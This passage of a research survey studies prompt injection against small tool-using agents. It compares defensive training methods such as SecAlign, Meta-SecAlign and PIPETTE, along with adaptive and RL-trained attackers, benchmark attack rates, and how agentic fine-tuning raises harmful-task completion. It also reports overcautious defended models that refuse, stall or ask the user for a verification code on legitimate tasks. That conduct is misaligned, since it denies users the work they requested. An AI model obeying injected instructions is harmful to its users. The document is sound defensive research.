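The starting figures also depend heavily on the set-up. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 57.7% of the tasks here but 33.0% in Xu and colleagues' runs, which turned off the model's written reasoning. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 7.6% of the time here and 3.6% in their runs. Differences this large could hide a real effect of training, so the harness and settings have to be the same before and after training.

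Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, also tested a model against injections before and after training, though the training didn't target tool use. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow its system prompt, including when a user's message conflicts with it. On AgentDojo's easiest tasks, utility under attack rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9%. Those rates are consistent with 330 attacked runs, in which case successful attacks would have fallen from 14 to 3. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can learn to follow instructions more closely without obeying injected ones more often, provided that the training teaches it whose instructions to follow.

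### Harmless training and harmful requests

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) give the clearest warning about tool-use training. They trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmless examples of web browsing and, separately, of writing and running code, then asked the models to do harmful things, such as sharing files illegally. Because the user makes these requests, the tests measure willingness to help a malicious user, not resistance to injection.

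In the web tests, the models changed as follows. The last column is calculated from the two before it and covers harmful tasks that a model neither completed nor refused.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 44.4% → 30.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 69.8% → 41.3% |
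| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 82.5% → 30.2% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between capability and safety, but for Qwen and GLM the results look mainly like an increase in skill. Llama refused much less often after training. Qwen refused more often, yet it completed four times as many harmful tasks because it had previously failed most of them.

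Even for Llama, skill seems to matter more than willingness. The percentages fit a set of 63 harmful tasks. Before training, Llama refused 20 and completed 15 of the other 43, or 35%. After training, it refused 5 and completed 39 of the other 58, or 67%. If only the refusals had changed, it would have completed about 32% of all the harmful tasks, compared with about 46% if only its success on unrefused tasks had changed. It actually completed 61.9%. This calculation is rough, because a model may be more likely to refuse the tasks it could have completed.

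The coding tests give better evidence that willingness changed. Refusals fell for all three models, from 15.2% to 2.6% for Llama, from 13.7% to 1.5% for GLM and from 6.0% to 3.1% for Qwen. Harmful completions rose by 9 to 28 percentage points. The paper gives conflicting figures for Llama's success on harmless coding tasks after training, so they can't safely be used to rule out greater skill as the explanation for its rise in harmful completions. The main results give 71.8%, the same as before training, but another table gives 84.3%.

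Hahm and colleagues also found that all of the original Llama's refusals in the web tests began with "I cannot", and that training on agent tasks made the model much more likely to open with an action. When they forced the trained model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

This mechanism means the results may not apply to injections, because a model can resist an injection without refusing anything. For example, a model asked to summarise an inbox should ignore any injected instructions and carry on with the summary, so its correct response starts with an action or an answer. Training could weaken the habit of opening with a refusal without changing the model's ability to ignore injected instructions.

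### Harmful searches after reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues found a less visible problem in models trained to search. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and three Qwen-2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and tested them with harmful requests, such as asking how to launder money. Another language model scored the responses and search queries for safety.

Without manipulation, training hardly affected refusals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for the Qwen models and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. The trained Qwen models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of money laundering. But Llama still wrote harmful queries in many cases, despite its high refusal score.

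The difference became clear when Yang and colleagues used a short trigger that made the models search before they could refuse. The original models tended to search once, fairly safely, and stop, while the trained ones wrote a series of harmful queries. The safety of the queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. Yang and colleagues describe these in their introduction as drops relative to the original models, but in their results section they describe the 69.6% as the effect of the trigger, so training may account for only part of that drop.

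Yang and colleagues think the reward caused the problem. A query that closely matches the question is more likely to find the answer, so training favours it even when the question is harmful. They also found a pattern in the models' activations that affects how safe a query is, and training shifted the models towards the harmful end. When they added a penalty for this shift to the reward, the models became as safe as the originals within 200 training steps, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The models therefore didn't have to become less safe to learn to search well, but nothing in the original reward discouraged it.

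### When safety training survives

Plaut's results are more reassuring, though they concern a third kind of safety. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which language models simulate the tools and score the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the dose and changed the record before safety training, but asked the user afterward.

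Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. Some copies got only safety training (S), some only helpfulness training (H), and some got safety training followed by helpfulness training (S,H). The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (safety of S,H − safety of H) ÷ (safety of S − safety of H).

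On average, 84% of the earlier safety gain survived helpfulness training, though individual models ranged from 64% to slightly above 100%. The result was the same for two strengths of training. In the opposite order, safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

Plaut's result is compatible with the other two studies. Hahm and colleagues and Yang and colleagues started with whatever safety training the developers had provided, while Plaut first added safety training on the same kind of agent tasks used in the later training. The original models scored poorly on ToolEmu and usually acted at the first opportunity. Safety training may last better when it covers the same situations as later training. But Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would produce a high persistence score whether or not the safety training was durable.

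Helpfulness training also differs somewhat from training for tool use. The four models could already call tools, and the training mainly changed which actions they tended to take. None of the ToolEmu results measures how a model responds when an e-mail contains a stranger's instruction.

### Do these results carry over to injections?

Training a model to refuse harmful user requests may also help it resist injections. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this training substantially improved the InjecAgent scores of 7- and 14-billion-parameter agents, and agents that also trained on malicious tool output did best. If so, a model that unlearns refusal might become easier to inject.

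InjecAgent probably makes this link look stronger than it is, because many of its attacks request actions that look dangerous whoever asks for them, such as unlocking the front door. A model can resist some of these attacks by recognising the harm, without noticing where the request came from. Recognising harm won't help when the attacker wants an ordinary action, like forwarding a file.

The form of an attack can also matter as much as its content. *TRACER* (2026) describes a model trained against malicious follow-up messages. Attacks in that form succeeded 18% of the time, but the same attacks succeeded 53% of the time in retrieved text. If resistance transfers this poorly between two places in the context, results about a user's harmful requests don't reliably predict how often a model will obey instructions in an e-mail. They are a good reason to test for a side effect on injections,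 but they don't show that there is one.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would start with one small model that has room to improve, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and train several copies of it:

- one on successful tool-use records with no attacks
- one on the same records with injections that the correct calls ignore
- one on the same amount of text that has nothing to do with tools

The last copy is necessary because any further training might weaken what a model learned earlier. If the last copy becomes as easy to inject as the first, tool-use training isn't the cause. Each kind of training should run several times with different random seeds, and every copy should be tested on the same attacks in the same harness.

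The harder problem is that the trained model will be better at carrying out the attacker's goal. Researchers can measure this by giving each copy the attacker's goals as ordinary requests from the user, with no injection. A rough estimate of how often it adopts an injected goal is then

adoption rate ≈ attack success rate ÷ success rate when the user asks for the same thing.

In an invented example, attacks succeed 8% of the time before training, and the model completes the attacker's tasks 40% of the time when the user requests them. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimated adoption rate of 20%. After training, the figures rise to 14% and 70%, so the estimate is still 20% and the whole increase in attack success comes from skill. If attacks instead succeeded 21% of the time after training, the estimate would be 30%, and training would have made the model more likely to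 follow injected instructions.

The model's success on the attacker's tasks when asked directly is a better baseline for attack success than benign utility. Using it still assumes that a model carries out an injected goal in the middle of another job as reliably as a direct request. It helps to include goals that the model almost always completes before tool-use training, such as opening a link. Training leaves little room for skill to improve on these, so a rise in attack success would have to come from something else. Some tests should also show the model a prepared tool output, as InjecAgent does, so that a more thorough agent doesn't seem easier to inject just because it reads more.

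An 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success rate from 8% to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 880 independent attacked runs for each copy of the model. AgentDojo has 949 pairs, but they aren't independent, so one pass through the benchmark wouldn't be enough to detect a change of that size reliably.

The training would take fairly little compute. Wang and colleagues adjusted only about 55 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, less than 1% of the model. They built their training data by adding attacks to clean records, so the most important missing copy of the model is one trained on the original clean records.

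## How are small models trained to resist injections?

Training on tool-use examples without injections does not teach a model to ignore injected instructions. Researchers therefore add injections to the training examples and train the model to do the user's task anyway. Since 2024, they have changed both where the injections come from and how they score the model's answers during training.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

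*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate instructions from data in a language model's input. It compares prompt injection to an old weakness of the telephone network. Payphones used to signal the end of a call with a tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice, so people could get free calls by playing that tone into the handset, for example with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies fixed this by carrying control signals and voices separately.

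It reserves special tokens as delimiters between the instruction and the data. A filter deletes these delimiters from the data so that an attacker can't fake the end of the data section. Training starts from a model that can continue text but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Some training examples are ordinary instructions with good answers. Others have an extra instruction in the data, and the target answer ignores it. As in teaching tool calls, the loss is −log p(y_w | x), where x is now the whole input and y_w is the answer to the real instruction.

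After this training, hand-written attacks on Llama and Mistral models succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automatically optimised attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection, but only from 97% to 58% for one that uses the target model's own parameters to search for effective text. These results are dated because the models are old and the tasks were single questions without tools, such as whether an e-mail was trying to sell something.

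### Ranking the sources of instructions

Two months after StruQ, *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) replaced the two channels with a ranking that puts system prompts above user messages and user messages above tool output. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking.

A lower-ranked instruction can be compatible with a higher-ranked one or conflict with it. If the system prompt sets up a car sales assistant, the assistant should follow a customer's request to speak Spanish but not an instruction to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues made different training data for the two cases. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. The model was trained to answer the complete request. For conflicting instructions, it was trained to give the answer it would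 have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise continue.

For indirect injection, they took examples of a model browsing the web and had a second language model insert instructions into the search results. They trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward for confusing the first model. The target response was again the original answer. All of this data treated instructions in web pages and tool output as conflicting. That keeps the training simple, but it doesn't teach a model what to do when the user asks it to work through a to-do list on a web page.

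The researchers trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers as the reward. The model became 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system prompt and more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, which the researchers had left out of the training data. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

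OpenAI later trained GPT-4o mini and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b to follow the hierarchy, but the open model is still vulnerable. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five static attacks on gpt-oss-20b in AgentDojo succeeded 47.3% of the time on average. The hierarchy training may still have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with a copy that lacks it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the ranking to five levels and weighted more serious violations more heavily in the loss.

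### Preferring one answer to another

StruQ's loss makes the right answer more likely but doesn't directly penalize the wrong one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that raising the right answer's probability may hardly affect that of the answer the attacker wants, because a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible answers of 20 tokens. By contrast, when a program sorts e-mails into two groups, making one label more likely always makes the other less likely.

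SecAlign therefore uses preference optimisation, with a preferred and a rejected answer for every input. Software can build these examples without human raters. It takes one item from a public collection of instructions and answers, then adds the instruction from another, randomly chosen item to the first item's data. In the paper's own example, the parts are:

- instruction: write a Python function for the task in the data
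- data: determine whether a number is prime, followed by the injected question of whether dinosaurs exist
- preferred answer (y_w): a Python function that tests for prime numbers
- rejected answer (y_l): a sentence saying that dinosaurs are extinct

The loss, known as direct preference optimisation, is

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original.

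Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. As an invented example, suppose training leaves the probability of the Python function unchanged and lowers the log-probability of the dinosaur answer by 30. The number inside σ becomes 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × (−30) = 3, and the loss falls to about 0.05. StruQ's loss would stay the same because it depends only on the probability of the Python function.

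The gradient for each pair is also proportional to 1 − σ(z), which in this example drops from 0.5 to about 0.05. Pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore influence training the most.

In experiments on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300. An answer with a log-probability of −140 would already practically never appear by chance, but SecAlign's extra margin matters when an attacker searches for wording that raises the probability.

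SecAlign resisted optimised attacks much better than StruQ. The strongest of these attacks succeeded in 89% of test cases on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ cut these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign cut them to 1% and 8%. Each test had 208 text tasks, and the attacker only had to make the answer begin with a particular word. Like the other 2024 results, these are dated, and they do not show whether the trained model could still work as an agent.

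### From text tasks to agents

*Meta-SecAlign* found that the original SecAlign training cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had put every training injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which at the start of an AgentDojo run is the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty answer.

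The new recipe, SecAlign++, uses the same loss with different training examples. The injection is at the beginning of the data in 45% of the examples and at the end in another 45%. The other 10% imitate a finished answer followed by a new request, which only makes sense at the end. Because the injection is often at the beginning, the model can no longer succeed by ignoring the last instruction and has to learn which part of the input is data. The chat template marks that part with a separate role for untrusted text.

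The second change is in who writes the training answers. SecAlign used old answers from an early OpenAI model, while *Meta-SecAlign* has the original model write both, the preferred one from the clean input and the rejected one from the injected instruction alone. The two answers then differ in which instruction they follow, not in style. GPT-5's answers were better, but training the 70B model on them worked less well than training it on its own. Attacks in SEP, a benchmark of about 9,000 text tasks, succeeded 36.2% of the time with GPT-5's answers and 4.0% with the model's own.

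The training set has 19,157 pairs made from ordinary instructions, not from agent tasks. Training the 8B version takes less than half an hour on eight data-centre graphics cards. For the other sizes, attack success rates changed as follows:

| Model | SEP | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 97.3% → 5.8% | 3.3% → 1.7% | 3.4% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (larger) | 98.9% → 6.4% | 22.9% → 2.3% | 26.7% → 2.2% |
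| Llama 3.3 70B (larger) | 99.7% → 4.0% | 53.8% → 0.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout, 109B (larger) | 96.2% → 5.4% | 1.0% → 0% | 4.9% → 1.2% |

For the one small model in the table, SEP is better evidence than AgentDojo. In the *Meta-SecAlign* runs, only 3.4% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B-2507, so training could lower the rate only slightly. With AgentDojo's standard attack, the same model's rate was 16.8% in Xu and colleagues' runs and 27.4% in He and colleagues' runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the *Meta-SecAlign* runs repeated the user's request after the tool output, which protects untrained models too. On SEP, which counts an attack as successful if any of six wordings works, training lowered the rate from nearly 100% to under 6%.

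To check whether the 70B model got such results by suppressing anything that looks like an instruction, the researchers gave it 804 imperative sentences and asked it to rewrite each one more concisely. Before training, the model paraphrased only 19.8% correctly, often because it obeyed the sentence instead of rewriting it. After training, it paraphrased 78.9% correctly. The researchers also hid between two and ten injections in the middle of news articles, a position that the training never used. Training reduced the success rate of these attacks from 52.9% to zero. The 70B model seems to have learned something more general than how to recognize a particular position or phrase, but nobody ran these two checks on a small model.

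### When the attacker adapts

Resistance to fixed attacks only partly carries over to attacks optimised against the model. For an attack that uses the model's parameters to optimise the injected text, *Meta-SecAlign* reports that the success rate fell from 87.0% to 20.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.1% to 47.1% for the 70B model. These results are better than the original SecAlign's, but still not good enough to rely on.

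The paper calls this attacker unrealistically strong because the attack needs full access to the model, but everyone has that access when the weights are open. The attack is harder to use against agents, however, because it has to calculate how each change to the text affects the final result, which it can't do through a tool call.

Attackers can do well without access to a model's parameters by observing how the agent responds and rewriting their attacks. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences on two types of agent, with attacks designed for each defence. These attacks consistently succeeded more than half the time, more often than ordinary attacks did against undefended agents. The adaptive attacks were stronger, so this doesn't mean the defences made the agents more vulnerable. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar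 finding for twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Both sets included defences other than trained models, so these figures aren't estimates for SecAlign or its successors. But *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that strong adaptive attacks still work against its own models.

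### Why more attacks can make a weaker defence

One obvious response is to train the agent on stronger attacks. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, then train the agent on every injection that works. He et al. tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence.

They used two existing attack systems, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on Qwen3-4B-2507 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each system practised on AgentDyn's 560 attacked pairs. The researchers then trained the agents on each collection, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt was

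r = u × (1 − a),

where u is 1 if it completes the user's task and a is 1 if it carries out the attacker's.

The final test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training. One was static and imitated chat formatting. The other two were adaptive searches with about 250 tries per pair, in which one small language model rewrote the injection and another scored how close each attempt came to succeeding. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, He and colleagues' own attack system.

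| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B: worst rate after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B: worst rate after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: successful injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: worst rate after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
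| Llama-3.1-8B: worst rate after supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded in 68.75% of the practice pairs on Qwen3-4B, about twice RL-Hammer's 33.39%. But attackers hijacked the agent on 19 of the 40 pairs after it was trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection, and on only 11 after it was trained on RL-Hammer's.

The evidence for a general pattern is thin. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but apart from the gap of 19 to 11, the differences are only one or two pairs. Even that gap would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two rates came from separate samples of 40. Training also involves randomness, so repeating it might change the order. It's safer to conclude that a larger collection didn't reliably help.

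The 40 pairs are also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose only pairs on which static attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. The rates would therefore probably be lower across all of AgentDojo.

### Counting strategies instead of attacks

He and colleagues' explanation is that attack systems keep repeating one trick. Once a system finds one that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn high rewards by using it on every task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have mechanisms to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

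To measure variety of method, the researchers had a language model describe in general terms how each successful injection redirected the agent. They converted every description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looked for a small set of shared strategies. If X holds the descriptions, D holds 32 strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description, they minimised

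½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term is the error from using the strategies in place of the descriptions. The second term grows as the descriptions rely more heavily on the strategies, so it favours explanations that use only a few. Another language model then scored how fully the known strategies explain a new injection, from E = 0 for a new method to E = 1 for a familiar one.

On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's strategies scored about 0.20 for explaining the chat-formatting attack, and the score stopped rising early in the run. PISmith's score levelled off or drifted down. This fits the idea that both systems had stopped finding new methods, but the evidence relies on a language model's judgements, which nobody has checked against human graders.

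PIPETTE-Red adds a reward for new methods:

r_new = a × (1 − E).

A successful injection with a score of 0.9 earns an extra reward of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed injection earns no extra reward, however original it is. The software rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a trick soon stops earning the extra reward. The resulting collection explained the chat-formatting attack with a score of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

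Training on PIPETTE-Red's collection gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings. This is better evidence that variety helps than the comparison between the two older systems, although PIPETTE-Red's collection was also the largest, and the systems sampled attacks differently. He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

### Training the agent on the collection

Part of supervised fine-tuning's apparent safety advantage over reinforcement learning in the table may come from the model doing less. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present, down from 40.2%. After reinforcement learning on the same collection, it completed 29.9%. The simple reward explains some of the loss under reinforcement learning. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task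 earns zero, the same as one that follows the injection, so it gets no signal that ignoring the injection was right.

PIPETTE's second stage, PIPETTE-Blue, is meant to give more precise feedback. It begins with 384 demonstrations that the model writes itself. In these, before acting, the model checks whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned call serves the user's request. Reinforcement learning follows on a mix of attacked and clean tasks, with an extra reward for making these checks properly.

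The remaining part is a variant of self-distillation, because the model's own probabilities supply the feedback. The developer knows exactly where each training injection is. After the model has written an action, the software calculates how likely each token would have been if a note had told the model to ignore the injection, and again if the note had told it to obey. The token's score is

log[ p(token | note to ignore) ÷ p(token | note to obey) ].

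Suppose the model writes the attacker's account number, and one token of that number has a probability of 0.01 with the first note and 0.50 with the second. The token's score is log(0.01/0.50), or about −3.9, so training makes it less likely. In practice, the software adjusts and caps the scores so that they don't overwhelm the main reward. Tokens that serve the user's task get positive scores even if the agent later fails. The notes are used only during training.

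He and colleagues tested these parts separately on Qwen3-4B with the chat-formatting attack:

| Training | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with the simple reward | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks added | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With token scores added (full PIPETTE) | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

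Ordinary reinforcement learning on the varied collection accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success. The checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task while under attack. Benign utility is higher with the token scores, but the difference is about four tasks out of 97 and could be chance.

### How well PIPETTE's resistance holds

After the full training, the average success rate of five static attacks on AgentDojo fell from 33.3% to 0.48% for Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.43% for Llama-3.1-8B. This wasn't because the agents did less work, since utility under attack rose from 44.5% to 57.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.1% to 39.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and benign utility rose slightly for both. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded 0.70% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 0.50% against Llama-3.1-8B. The two larger models also improved, although 2.2% of the static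 attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded against gpt-oss-20b.

The training included none of the AgentDojo tasks, but they weren't entirely new. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share tools for e-mail, calendars, banking and files. Some of the attackers' goals are also similar, such as transferring money to an outside account.

The adaptive searches on the 40 hard pairs were more successful:

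| Model | Training for resistance | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | *Meta-SecAlign* | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (larger) | None added | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (larger) | Instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

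Tree search branches out from promising injections and drops weak ones. Genetic search keeps a varied population of injections and combines ideas from them. In SecOPD, another recent training method, the model learns from a teacher that sees the same context without the injection.

PIPETTE had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, the genetic search broke 7 pairs before any defence training, 5 after *Meta-SecAlign* and 1 after PIPETTE. These counts are too small to show how much better PIPETTE is. The comparison also favours PIPETTE, because its training used agent tasks with tools like AgentDojo's, while *Meta-SecAlign*'s used general text. On static attacks, the two were nearly equal, with PIPETTE averaging 0.43% and *Meta-SecAlign* 0.81%.

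Llama-3.1-8B is the only small model tested with adaptive attacks after the full training. It was already hard to attack before training, and it completed only about 40% of the tasks with no attacker present. Qwen3-4B uses tools better, but He and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks only after the simpler kinds of training.

The searches were also weaker than a determined attacker's could be. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, although the paper's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defence. The researchers trained each agent once and didn't then train a new attack system against it. They acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that exist only in the hardened model.

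## Does training for resistance cost tool-use skill?

Training a small model to resist injections can make it useless as an agent, but it doesn't have to. Methods that bring the same model to nearly the same attack success rate can leave it with very different levels of tool-use skill. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the training method and data rather than from resistance itself.

### Agents that fail before reading anything

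The worst losses come from the older training methods. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with and without StruQ or SecAlign training, and looked at the first step of each run. At that point the agent has seen only its instructions, its tools and the user's request, so tool outputs can't have caused any failures.

| Model | Training | Valid first action | Refusal | Unusable output |
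|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% |
| | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% |
| | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% |

The agent can try again after a failed step, but it often fails in the same way. After SecAlign training, Mistral-7B hit the ten-step limit in 99.0% of its runs, up from 49.5%, and Llama-3-8B in 36.1%, up from 13.4%. Li and Zhao appear to count any run that ended before the limit as completed, even if the agent did the task incorrectly. By this measure, the untrained Llama-3-8B completed 86.6% of the tasks, while its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, completed only about 21% to 40% in the studies that checked the results. The first-step figures are therefore more reliable evidence of damage.

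They also tested a Llama-3.1-8B trained with the newer *Meta-SecAlign* method, and it wrote a valid first action 94.8% of the time. They compared it only with the older Llama-3-8B in these tests, so the result shows that the model still works but not how much skill it lost.

*Meta-SecAlign* has a better-controlled comparison, although on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Its versions all use the same preference loss and differ only in their training examples. The model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks whether it was trained with SecAlign's old injection positions or with its old answers. Replacing both raised this to 84.5%, compared with 59.8% before any training. Attacks succeeded at most 1.9% of the time against each of the three versions, so the two that lost tool-use skill gained almost no extra resistance over the third. The third version's 25-point gain was measured with no attacker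 present, so resistance can't explain it, and the training must have helped with tool use in some other way.

### Drift on harmless inputs

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, describe two ways in which this kind of training changes a model's behaviour when nobody is attacking it. One is drift, a general shift in the probabilities that the model gives to the next token. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the original model's probability for token v and q(v) is the trained model's, then

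D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) × log[p(v) ÷ q(v)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Because p and q play different roles, swapping them gives a different number, and the researchers report both. They call D_KL(p ‖ q) the forward divergence and D_KL(q ‖ p) the reverse.

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The original model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The forward divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037, and the reverse is about 0.044.

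The researchers trained copies of Gemma-4-12B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and self-distillation, in which a copy learns to match the original model's probabilities. Each method used the same 5,000 tool-use records with injections, ran for 313 steps and adjusted the same small set of added parameters. The researchers then took 500 ordinary questions on science, trivia and arithmetic that the original model answers correctly, with no tools or injections. They gave each trained copy the original model's answers and compared the copy's probabilities with the original's at every token. They repeated this comparison after longer training on 10,000 records.

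| Training | Forward, 5,000 records | Reverse, 5,000 records | Forward, 10,000 records | Reverse, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

After the shorter training, drift was 29 to 55 times lower with self-distillation than with the other two. The self-distilled copy and the original agreed on the most likely token at 99.3% of positions.

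Models drift during supervised fine-tuning because the loss depends only on the probability of the token in the example answer. The loss is the same however the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, including those the original model rated nearly as high.

Preference optimisation has a less obvious gap because its loss depends only on the margin between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. In the earlier example, the log-probability of the rejected answer about dinosaurs fell by 30 while that of the preferred answer stayed the same. The loss would be identical if the log-probability of the preferred answer fell by 10 and that of the rejected answer fell by 40.

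This can happen in a single training step. Let g_w and g_l be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the preferred and the rejected answer more likely. A small step of size α changes the preferred answer's log-probability by about

α × (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l).

Training can widen the margin between the right and wrong answers while making the right answer less likely. This happens when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. SecAlign-style training also scores both answers with the injection present, so its loss never directly compares the trained model with the original model on clean text.

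Self-distillation had an advantage in this test because its loss is the forward divergence that the test measures. But the questions were of a different kind from the training records, so the low drift carried over to new material. Dhouib and colleagues say they haven't shown that drift causes the loss of skill. A model can change its wording a good deal and still make the right tool calls.

### Refusing to act on legitimate guidance

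The other change is easier to connect with failed tasks. In one example, a user asks the agent to change an account password, and a tool sends a verification code to an inbox that the agent can read. The original Gemma-4-12B reads the code and completes the task. A defended version stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was instructed to complete the whole task without the user's help.

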